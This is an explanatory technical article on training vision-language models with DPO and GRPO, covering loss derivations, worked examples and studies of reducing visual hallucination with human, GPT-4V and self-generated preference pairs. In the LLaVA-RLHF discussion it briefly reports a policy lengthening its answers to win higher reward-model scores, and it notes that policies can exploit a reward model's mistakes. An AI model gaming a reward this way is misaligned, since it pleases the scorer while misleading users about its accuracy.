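# Training multimodal reasoning models with DPO and GRPO: preferences, visual rewards and their failures

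## How vision-language models, DPO and GRPO work

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives images or video. It can take a photograph of a car park and the question "How many red cars are there?" and answer in text, often after several lines of written reasoning. Developers train a VLM in two phases. Pretraining, on very large collections of text, images and captions, gives the model most of its knowledge. Post-training is far shorter and adjusts how the model answers. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, and continues with a method that trains it on judgements of which answers are better.

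Much of the published work on VLMs uses two such methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one marked better and one marked worse. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to one question, scores each of them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. Both were developed for text-only models, and extending them to images took almost no new mathematics, because the image is just part of the input along with the question. It is much less clear that a model tuned this way learns to use the image. Training that rewards good answers may not reward using the image, and how much it does depends on the model's architecture and on what each method scores.

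### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each turned into a vector (a long list of numbers). Images have to be converted into the same form. According to the survey *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), modern VLMs have converged on three components to handle images. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a projector (also called an adapter, connector or merger) converts them into the language model's format. The language model then receives them in one sequence with the text tokens.

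Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an early version of this design, called LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix. If $g$ is the vision encoder and $I$ the image, then

$$Z = g(I), \qquad H = WZ,$$

where $Z$ holds the image features, $W$ is the projection matrix, and $H$ is a row of visual tokens with the same length as the language model's word vectors.

Many GRPO experiments start from Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector of 1,280 numbers for each patch. The projector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end and passes the result through a small two-layer network, which produces a single vector of 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. Each visual token therefore covers 28 by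 28 pixels. A photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 4,800 patches and then 1,200 visual tokens, while the question about red cars adds perhaps ten text tokens.

Not every VLM follows this plan. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) distinguishes projectors that keep every patch from resamplers, which compress an image into a fixed number of tokens (64 in Flamingo and 32 in BLIP-2, two early VLMs). Some recent models have no separate encoder and feed patches straight to the language model; *NeoMME* (2026) counts Fuyu, EVE and Gemma 4 Unified among them. These differences hardly matter for DPO and GRPO, since both methods work with the probability of an answer given the image and the question, which any of these models can provide.

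The model writes its answer one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to question $q$ about image $I$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Researchers call the model being trained, viewed as this distribution over answers, the policy. Although the notation conditions the answer on the image, the image can have little influence on it. The language model's attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, and nothing in the architecture prevents the weights on those 1,200 visual tokens from being small.

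### Which parts training changes

Freezing a component means leaving its parameters unchanged while the rest of the model trains. In LLaVA, the vision encoder stayed frozen throughout training. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projection matrix on 595,000 captioned images, then trained the matrix and the language model together on question-and-answer examples.

Most current VLMs update the vision encoder and language model together during pretraining, as *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) notes. The same paper shows that the older approach of training only a projector can still work, since a projector of 50 million parameters was enough to connect a vision encoder to a frozen language model of 743 billion. Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, combines the two approaches. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a warm-up stage trains only the projector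 on about 67 billion tokens, and three further stages train every component on roughly 2.1 trillion tokens.

Developers often freeze the vision encoder again during post-training. Alibaba's Qwen team froze it for both the SFT and the DPO of Qwen2.5-VL, and ByteDance froze it for the SFT of Seed1.5-VL (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *Vision-G1* (2025) applies GRPO only to the language model part of Qwen2.5-VL. Some developers train even fewer parameters. The DPO stage in *Flash-VL 2B* (2025) adjusts 10.7 million parameters, in small matrices added to the language model and projector, compared with 1.7 billion in the earlier full-model stages.

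Freezing the encoder saves memory and time, and it can also help accuracy. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) reports better average scores when the encoder is frozen during reinforcement learning than when it is not, based on tests with two 38-billion-parameter models. The paper suggests that long chains of written reasoning may disturb the match between visual features and language. But freezing also limits what tuning can achieve, because any gain has to come from better use of the features the encoder already extracts. If the encoder doesn't register a small sign in the background, training on answers can't recover it.

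Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, updated all of a model's parameters, including the vision encoder's, on 20,000 preference examples. They used either SFT on the better answers or DPO on the pairs. They then detached the encoder and tested it alone by fitting a simple classifier to its features on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. With a 3-billion-parameter language model attached during training, the DPO-trained encoder scored 1.83 percentage points higher than the SFT-trained one. Training on preferences between pieces of text had changed how the encoder represents images. The effect is modest, and it isn't available to teams that freeze the encoder.

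### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict those comparisons, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty holds the policy near a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before this stage. With the image written in, RLHF maximises

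$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(I,q,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid I,q)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when they agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward outputs on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

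Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result: the policy that maximises the expression above has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid I,q) = \frac{1}{Z(I,q)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,q)\,\exp\!\big(r(I,q,y)/\beta\big),$$

so it is the reference model with high-reward answers made exponentially more likely. The normalising term $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

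$$r(I,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,q)} + \beta \log Z(I,q).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, now supplies the last step. It puts the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since $Z$ depends on the image and question but not on the answer, it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the DPO loss for one preference pair, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

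$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid I,q)}\right).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected answer about a twentieth of its reference probability. For an answer of 100 tokens, a log-ratio of +2 is an average shift of only 0.02 per token. The margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is about 0.69.

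DPO weights each update by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so the worse the policy orders a pair, the larger the weight. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at the margin just computed, and 0.62 at a margin of the same size but the opposite sign. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer is now less likely than before training. The KL penalty remains in the method through $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 1 between the log-ratios gives the same margin as a gap of 5 with $\beta = 0.1$, so a larger $\beta$ satisfies the loss with less movement away from the reference model.

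### GRPO and its groups

Before GRPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO reinforces answers that score better than expected for a given question. It estimates the expected score with an extra network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which removes the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average score as the expected score.

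The scores in *DeepSeekMath* still came from a learned reward model. Later work on reasoning mostly uses a verifiable reward, which a fixed rule computes from a known correct answer. Examples in the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) include exact-match answers in mathematics and a predicted region that earns 1 if its intersection over union with the true region (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) reaches 0.9. Such a rule needs no human judges during training and leaves no learned scorer for the policy to exploit, but it works only for questions whose answers a program can check. The reward is also usually an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer and ignores the reasoning that led to it (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforced MLLM*).

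If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Say the car park has three red cars and the policy writes five answers, ending in 3, 4, 2, 3 and 5. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.49, so the correct answers each get an advantage of about +1.22 and the wrong ones about −0.82.

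Developers often add a small bonus for following a required format, such as putting the reasoning between two markers and the result after them. The last two columns below include a format bonus of 0.5, which all five answers earn.

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +1.22 | 1.5 | +1.22 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.5 | −0.82 |
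| 2 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.5 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 1 | +1.22 | 1.5 | +1.22 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.5 | −0.82 |

When every answer earns the format bonus, the advantages don't change, because the mean rises by as much as each reward. The bonus affects them only when some answers don't earn it. If the fifth answer broke the format, its advantage would fall to −1.33 and those of the other two wrong answers would rise to −0.50. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the advantages either, so rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

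The advantages then enter the objective that GRPO maximises. With the image among the conditions it reads

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big\},$$

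$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid I,q,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid I,q,y_{i,<t})}.$$

Here $J_i$ is the contribution of answer $i$, averaged over its tokens. The ratio $\rho$ compares the current policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the snapshot that generated the answers. The objective increases when a token with a positive advantage becomes more likely or one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a correct "3" reinforces everything before it, including a sentence that misdescribes the picture.

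Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can push the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops adding to the objective once its probability has grown by 20% if it comes from a correct answer, or shrunk by 20% if it comes from a wrong one. Clipping matters only if the policy takes several steps on the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* took a single step per batch, so the ratio of new to old probabilities was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

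The KL penalty serves the same purpose as in RLHF, but GRPO estimates it token by token. If $u$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimate is $u - \log u - 1$. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, $u = 0.5$ and the estimate is 0.19. With the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is less than 0.01. Many reasoning projects now omit the penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

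### When a group teaches nothing

If all five answers are correct, or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The KL term may still pull the policy back towards the reference model, but the rewards for this question contribute nothing to the update.

How often this happens depends on difficulty. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the samples are independent, the chance of a mixed group is

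$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The probability that a group of five contains both correct and incorrect answers is 0.94 at $p = 0.5$, but only 0.41 at $p = 0.9$ or $p = 0.1$. As the policy improves, more questions produce groups in which every answer is correct, and these give no reward signal to learn from. Larger groups reduce the problem but require more computation. With 16 answers, the probability at $p = 0.9$ is 0.81.

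*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this by modifying GRPO to discard uniform groups and sample more questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. It also drops the KL penalty, weights all tokens equally regardless of answer length, and raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28. With a limit of 0.2, a token's probability can only rise from 0.01 to 0.012 in one round. Together, these changes raised accuracy on a text-only mathematics contest from 30% to 50%. Filtering out uniform groups, the last change added, raised it from 42% to 50%.

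*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to language models. RLOO compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers in its group. In the car park example, this gives +0.75 and −0.50, the same pattern as GRPO before it divides by the standard deviation.

### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs of answers, collected before training starts. The answers may come from an earlier version of the model or from other models, which makes them off-policy, and training may be wasted on mistakes the policy would never have made. Training takes little compute because it needs no sampling, and the pairs can cover anything a judge can compare, such as which of two long descriptions of a photograph contains fewer invented objects.

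GRPO trains on answers the current policy has just written, known as on-policy data, so its corrections apply to the errors the policy makes now. Generating these answers takes extra computation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and *DAPO* sampled 16. With a verifiable reward, GRPO also needs a scoring rule, which is easier to write for counting cars than for describing them. The methods can overlap, since developers can run DPO on freshly sampled pairs and GRPO with a learned reward model. There is some evidence that fresh samples justify the extra computation. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat DPO on all the datasets and models they tried, but the tasks were text-only and the scores came from a reward model.

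Despite these differences, both methods score the text of the answer. In the DPO loss, the image appears in all four probabilities, but the chosen and rejected answers share the same image, and the loss falls whenever the policy makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, whether or not it uses the image. If the chosen answers tend to be more cautious, or to mention fewer unlikely objects, the policy can learn that from the words alone. This is also a practical concern, since *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from DPO after removing every image.

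A verifiable reward does not check whether the policy used the image either, because the rule only compares the final answer with the key. A policy that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and 76% of its groups of five will contain both right and wrong answers. Those groups produce nonzero advantages, so the update reinforces the lucky guesses together with whatever reasoning preceded them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, make the general point that the GRPO objective contains no incentive for visually grounded answers. The data can still create pressure to use the image, because a policy that uses it will be right more often on questions that only the picture can settle. But when the wording of the question is enough to find the better answer, neither the DPO nor the GRPO formula requires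 the policy to use the image.

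## Where preference judgements about images come from

The DPO loss does not check answers against the image, so any pressure to describe the image correctly has to come from the person or model that judges which answer is better. Since 2023, researchers have tried crowdworkers, GPT-4, its image-reading version GPT-4V, open models, and the model being trained as judges. Nearly all of this work aims to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the image contradicts or doesn't support.

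In two common tests, Object HalBench and AMBER, a model describes a photograph in detail, and the test compares the objects mentioned with a list of those present. The hallucination rates below give the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination. AMBER also reports coverage, the share of listed objects that the description mentions. Coverage matters because a model can lower its hallucination rate by describing less.

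### Crowdworkers and a reward model

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers from a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, or 30 cents a comparison. They told workers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break a tie. The team then trained a reward model on these choices and optimised the policy against it with PPO to produce LLaVA-RLHF.

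The reward model was itself a fine-tuned LLaVA that output a score instead of text, so it shared the policy's trouble in matching words to images. In early experiments it sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations, so it was given written facts along with the image and the answer. For ordinary photographs these were five human-written captions, which made it easier to detect objects the policy had invented. For one set of knowledge questions they were three written explanations of the correct answer. Sun and colleagues also penalised wrong choices on questions with a known answer, as well as length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

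The 7-billion-parameter policy was tested on LLaVA-Bench, which evaluates conversation, and on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions written to provoke hallucinations. GPT-4 grades each MMHal-Bench answer from 0 to 6.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with facts | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

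A larger reward model made the answers more pleasing but not more accurate. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy writing longer answers to get higher scores from the reward model. Accuracy improved only when the reward model was given the facts, though the penalties may explain part of that improvement.

### Corrections instead of rankings

Two long descriptions are often hard to rank, since each may get something right that the other gets wrong. A ranking also gives the policy no direct signal about which words determined it. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to correct the wrong phrases. The corrected text became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one, so the pair differed only where the model had made a mistake.

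The dataset has just 1,400 examples. The answers, from a 13-billion-parameter model called Muffin, average 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Invented or misnamed objects account for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 16.5%. To concentrate training on these phrases, Yu and colleagues replaced the log-probability in the DPO loss with a weighted average over tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y_u| + \gamma |y_c|}\Big[\sum_{t \in y_u} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{t \in y_c} \log p_t\Big].$$

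Here $x$ is the image and question, $y_u$ the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, and $\gamma = 5$. If 10 of 64 tokens are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 16% to 48%.

Training took under an hour on eight GPUs. Muffin's hallucination rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2% on Object HalBench, and from 74.7% to 55.5% on a broader test in which people marked every kind of error. The weighting accounted for little of this second drop, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5%. Fine-tuning on VQAv2, a human-labelled set of short visual questions, lowered the rate to 65.1% without any preference data, half of the total reduction. But that fine-tuning did not reduce invented objects, while the corrections cut their rate from about 34% to 22%.

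Training on only 200 corrections gave the model about the same hallucination rate as training on 2,200 whole-answer rankings from the LLaVA-RLHF project.

One test helps show whether a model relies on the picture or guesses from the type of scene. Yu and colleagues took the ten most common objects in living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, and measured how much more often models invented them in the matching scene than elsewhere. The average increase was 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 (the successor to LLaVA), 5.0 for GPT-4V and 1.7 for RLHF-V. RLHF-V's increase was small partly because its rate was low to begin with. For street scenes, its rate still doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6%.

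### Labels from GPT-4V and from open models

Human annotation is slow, so most later datasets use a model as the judge. *Silkie* (2023) had GPT-4V rate answers from a range of VLMs. Its helpfulness scale runs from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (adds valuable insight). Although the dataset has 80,000 examples, training Qwen-VL-Chat on it reduced hallucination on AMBER only slightly, from 31.0% to 29.0%.

Training on whole-answer rankings seems to do little to reduce hallucination, whether GPT-4V or people made them. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO, once on 10,000 of these GPT-4V judgements and once on the 10,000 human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. The hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 36.4% to 34.5% with the GPT-4V data and to 33.7% with the human data. On Object HalBench, the GPT-4V data lowered the rate from 54.7% to 49.0%, while the human data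 raised it to 58.3%.

GPT-4 can also do the job of RLHF-V's annotators. In HA-DPO (2023), it found and rewrote the errors in about 6,000 model answers. POVID instead has GPT-4V insert plausible errors into correct descriptions. This is cheap, but the model doesn't make these errors on its own, so training against them may not reduce the ones it does make. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) retested both methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that neither changed the AMBER rate by more than a point. Comparisons are safest within a single paper, because published results for the same method can differ widely. For HA-DPO, Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 35.6% with coverage of 52.1%, whereas Qiu and colleagues list 19.7% with coverage of 33.6%.

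In RLAIF-V (2024), the model being trained wrote both answers, and an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, checked their claims one by one. The answer with fewer errors became the chosen one. With 16,000 examples, the AMBER rate in the same retest fell from 34.7% to 16.2%, and coverage barely changed. An error present in both answers produces no signal, so the method needs a lot of data and several rounds of training. It may also reduce general ability. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, found that the RLAIF-V model scored 42.4% on CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, compared with 61.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B before this training.

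### Why borrowed answers teach little

Yang and colleagues think RLAIF-V did better than the others because both answers in each of its preference pairs were on-policy. They use the term more loosely than usual, to mean that the reference model gives the answer more than some small probability. A correction written by GPT-4V may be accurate but use phrasing that the reference model would almost never produce.

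If the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-100}$. An answer of the same length in the model's own style, at 0.7 per token, has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. Under the RLHF objective from which DPO derives, with $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that wrote the first, off-policy answer half the time would incur a KL penalty of about 11, compared with 1.7 for the answer in its own style. Learning an off-policy answer therefore incurs a very large penalty in practice, but Yang and colleagues' claim that a strictly off-policy answer can never be learned holds only in the limit where its reference probability is zero.

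DPO doesn't compute this penalty directly, and its update weight can shrink too early. If training raises the probability of each token in a 100-token chosen answer from 0.1 to 0.15, the answer's log-ratio is $100 \times \log 1.5$, or about 40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is already 4, even if the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed, and the update weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.017. Learning from this pair has almost stopped, yet the chosen answer still has a probability of around $10^{-82}$, too low for the model to ever write it.

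The loss can also fall without the chosen answer becoming more likely. The rejected answer is often the model's own text, so it starts with a high probability that training can lower. Lowering the probability of its tokens from 0.7 to 0.5 gives a margin of 3.4 by itself. The model then learns to avoid one wording without learning what to write instead. Yang and colleagues base their argument on the vanishing weight, but they also saw the chosen answer become less likely during DPO, as earlier studies had. They added a term to the loss to keep its probability from falling.

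Their measurements fit the account. On 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised, ordinary DPO left the probability of the revised text almost unchanged.

### OPA-DPO

Yang and colleagues' fix, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), moves the model towards the corrections before DPO starts. The model first answers a set of questions. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and rewrites the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. A short round of SFT on the rewritten answers and on reference answers makes both kinds of text likely under the model. DPO then uses the fine-tuned model as both its starting point and its reference model. The DPO stage also includes pairs that differ in the image instead of the text, which are discussed later with how DPO can ignore the image.

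The results below are all for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as Yang and colleagues measured them.

| Method | Judge or corrector | Examples | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | none | 0 | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 | 6,000 | 35.6% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| POVID | GPT-4V | 17,000 | 34.3% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% |
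| OPA-DPO, SFT step only | GPT-4V | 4,800 | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V | 4,800 | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

Running the same DPO stage without the SFT step gives 22.6% on AMBER. Each stage alone removes about a third of the hallucinating descriptions, and the two together remove two thirds. Some of that gain comes from caution, as coverage fell by almost four points, and Yang and colleagues note that the trained model avoids uncertain claims and answers "yes" less often.

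In OPA-DPO's own comparison, HSA-DPO reached 13.4% on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with 8,000 examples, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%, even though it trains on corrections from GPT-4 and GPT-4V without any alignment step. This complicates the argument, because corrections from outside the model can evidently work. Being off-policy may make them inefficient rather than useless.

SFT on a stronger model's text can also increase hallucination. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on detailed descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, fell below the original 85.9 and kept falling as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 descriptions. They attribute this to small details in the descriptions that the weaker model can't make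 out, so it learns to guess. OPA-DPO's SFT step reduced hallucination, perhaps because GPT-4V only edited what the model had already written.

### Models that write their own pairs

A model that hallucinates can still help correct its own descriptions, because it often recognises its errors when asked about them directly. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs. For each invented object, they asked the same model whether that object was in the image, and deleted it from the description if the answer was no. This cut the share of descriptions with an invented object from 49% to 36%.

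*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces AVES-DPO, a method in which the model rewrites its own descriptions. Software first breaks a description into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors check each object, and if they disagree, two large Qwen3-VL models check it. The Qwen3-VL models also check attributes and relations, and a verdict counts only when both checkers agree. The model in training then removes or replaces its errors, adds details it had left out, and sends the new text back for checking. If a description still fails after three attempts by the 7B model, Lim and colleagues discard the example.

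With 5,200 such pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 32.5% to 12.6% on AMBER and from 51.4% to 12.2% on Object HalBench. Training on the same number of examples built with GPT-4V gave 31.7% and 38.4%. This is the most direct support for on-policy data in the recent work, though the wording may not explain the whole gap. The self-written corrections had passed repeated checks, and GPT-4V makes errors of its own. Lim and colleagues measured a 29% hallucination rate in its descriptions on Object HalBench. Their method takes its phrasing from the model being corrected, but it also depends on outside knowledge, since the checkers are much larger than that model.

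The model again left more out, despite the step that adds missing details. Its coverage on AMBER fell from 50.5% to 40.8%. The 13B version did worse. Its AMBER rate fell only to 17.6%, and its total on MME, a broad test of perception, dropped from 1,528 to 1,364. Its score on the part of MME that tests reading text in images fell from 132.5 to 72.5.

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates preference pairs by changing what the model sees. It starts from cases where the model's attention falls on the right part of the image but the model still answers wrongly. In one kind of pair, the model gives the chosen answer when an enlarged crop of that region is added to the image, and the rejected answer when the region is partly erased. In the other kind, the chosen answer comes from the clean image and the rejected one from a copy with random noise. The pairs require no labelling, and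 the questions come from the RLHF-V dataset.

The gain on AMBER is modest, with LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate falling from 36.4% to 26.7%, but ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections only lowered it to 34.5%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the rate fell from 29.0% to 24.9%, and for the 3B version by less than a point. A test on TextVQA, whose questions concern text in photographs and come with a box around the answer, gives better evidence about how the model uses the image. Zhang and colleagues looked only at questions where the model already attended strongly to the right box. Accuracy on these questions rose from 66.3% to 70.1%, whereas DPO on the human corrections lowered it slightly, to 65.7%. The model seems to have become better at reading text it already attended to. Training on either kind of pair alone gave much weaker results.

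They also measured how far each dataset lies from what LLaVA-1.5-7B would write, using a score that is strongly negative for off-policy pairs. It averaged −58.5 for the RLHF-V corrections and +12.4 for the pairs made by cropping and erasing. The RLHF-V score doesn't isolate the effect of human correction, because the annotators had corrected Muffin's answers, so both sides of every pair came from a model other than LLaVA.

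Nam and Jeong have the model write its own answers and an outside model judge them. The model captions a photograph several times, and an image generator turns the captions into new pictures. A written hint names the objects that recur across the original and generated pictures. The model then writes several descriptions using this hint, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B picks the best- and worst-grounded ones for DPO. This cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.8% to 9.6% and raised its CV-Bench score from 61.9% to 64.4%, whereas RLAIF-V sharply lowered the CV-Bench score in their tests.

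### Easy and hard pairs

Training on an on-policy pair may improve the model little if it already assigns the chosen answer a much higher probability than the rejected one. Qiu and colleagues studied this in a set of 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from weakened images or from errors that a language model inserted. During ordinary DPO, the margin between chosen and rejected answers grew quickly on easy pairs and more slowly on hard ones. General ability also declined, with accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about photographs, falling from 62.0% to 45.3%.

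DA-DPO (difficulty-aware DPO) uses two pretrained models to estimate how easy each preference pair is. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA assigns each answer a log-probability. For each model, Qiu and colleagues convert the gap between the chosen and rejected answers into a number from 0 to 1. They average the two numbers with weights that reflect each model's accuracy on the dataset, add 1, and multiply $\beta$ by the result.

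With their base value of 0.2, an easy pair that scores 0.9 trains at $\beta = 0.38$ and a hard one that scores 0.1 trains at $\beta = 0.22$. A margin of 2 requires a gap between the log-ratios of 5.3 for the easy pair and 9.1 for the hard pair. The easy pair therefore reaches that margin sooner and changes the policy less.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER hallucination | Object HalBench hallucination | GQA accuracy |
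|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4% | 54.7% | 62.0% |
| DPO | 35.7% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| DA-DPO | 28.0% | 39.7% | 59.8% |

Much of the benefit comes from avoiding damage. Deleting the easy pairs worked less well and left GQA accuracy between 53% and 56%. The hardest pairs aren't reliably the best. When Qiu and colleagues trained on each quarter of the data separately, the hardest quarter didn't reduce hallucination the most. They suspect labelling errors, such as correct answers marked as rejected.

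### Reward models and the accuracy of judges

A learned reward model, such as the one in LLaVA-RLHF, can score new answers throughout training, unlike a fixed set of pairs. Later examples include UnifiedReward and R1-Reward, both general-purpose reward models for images from 2025. The policy can then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which a later section covers.

The accuracy of such judges depends on the kind of text they compare. In the data that Qiu and colleagues used, CLIP was better at picking the chosen answer between captions, and LLaVA was better between answers to questions. Giving a judge written facts about the image helps only if those facts are complete. Sun and colleagues gave a text-only GPT-4 the names of the objects in each MMHal-Bench image and a human answer, and it agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues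 found GPT-4 unreliable on the same benchmark because the annotations left out too much of the images' content, so they used human judges for the hallucination rate instead.

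## CLIP-DPO: ranking answers by image-text similarity

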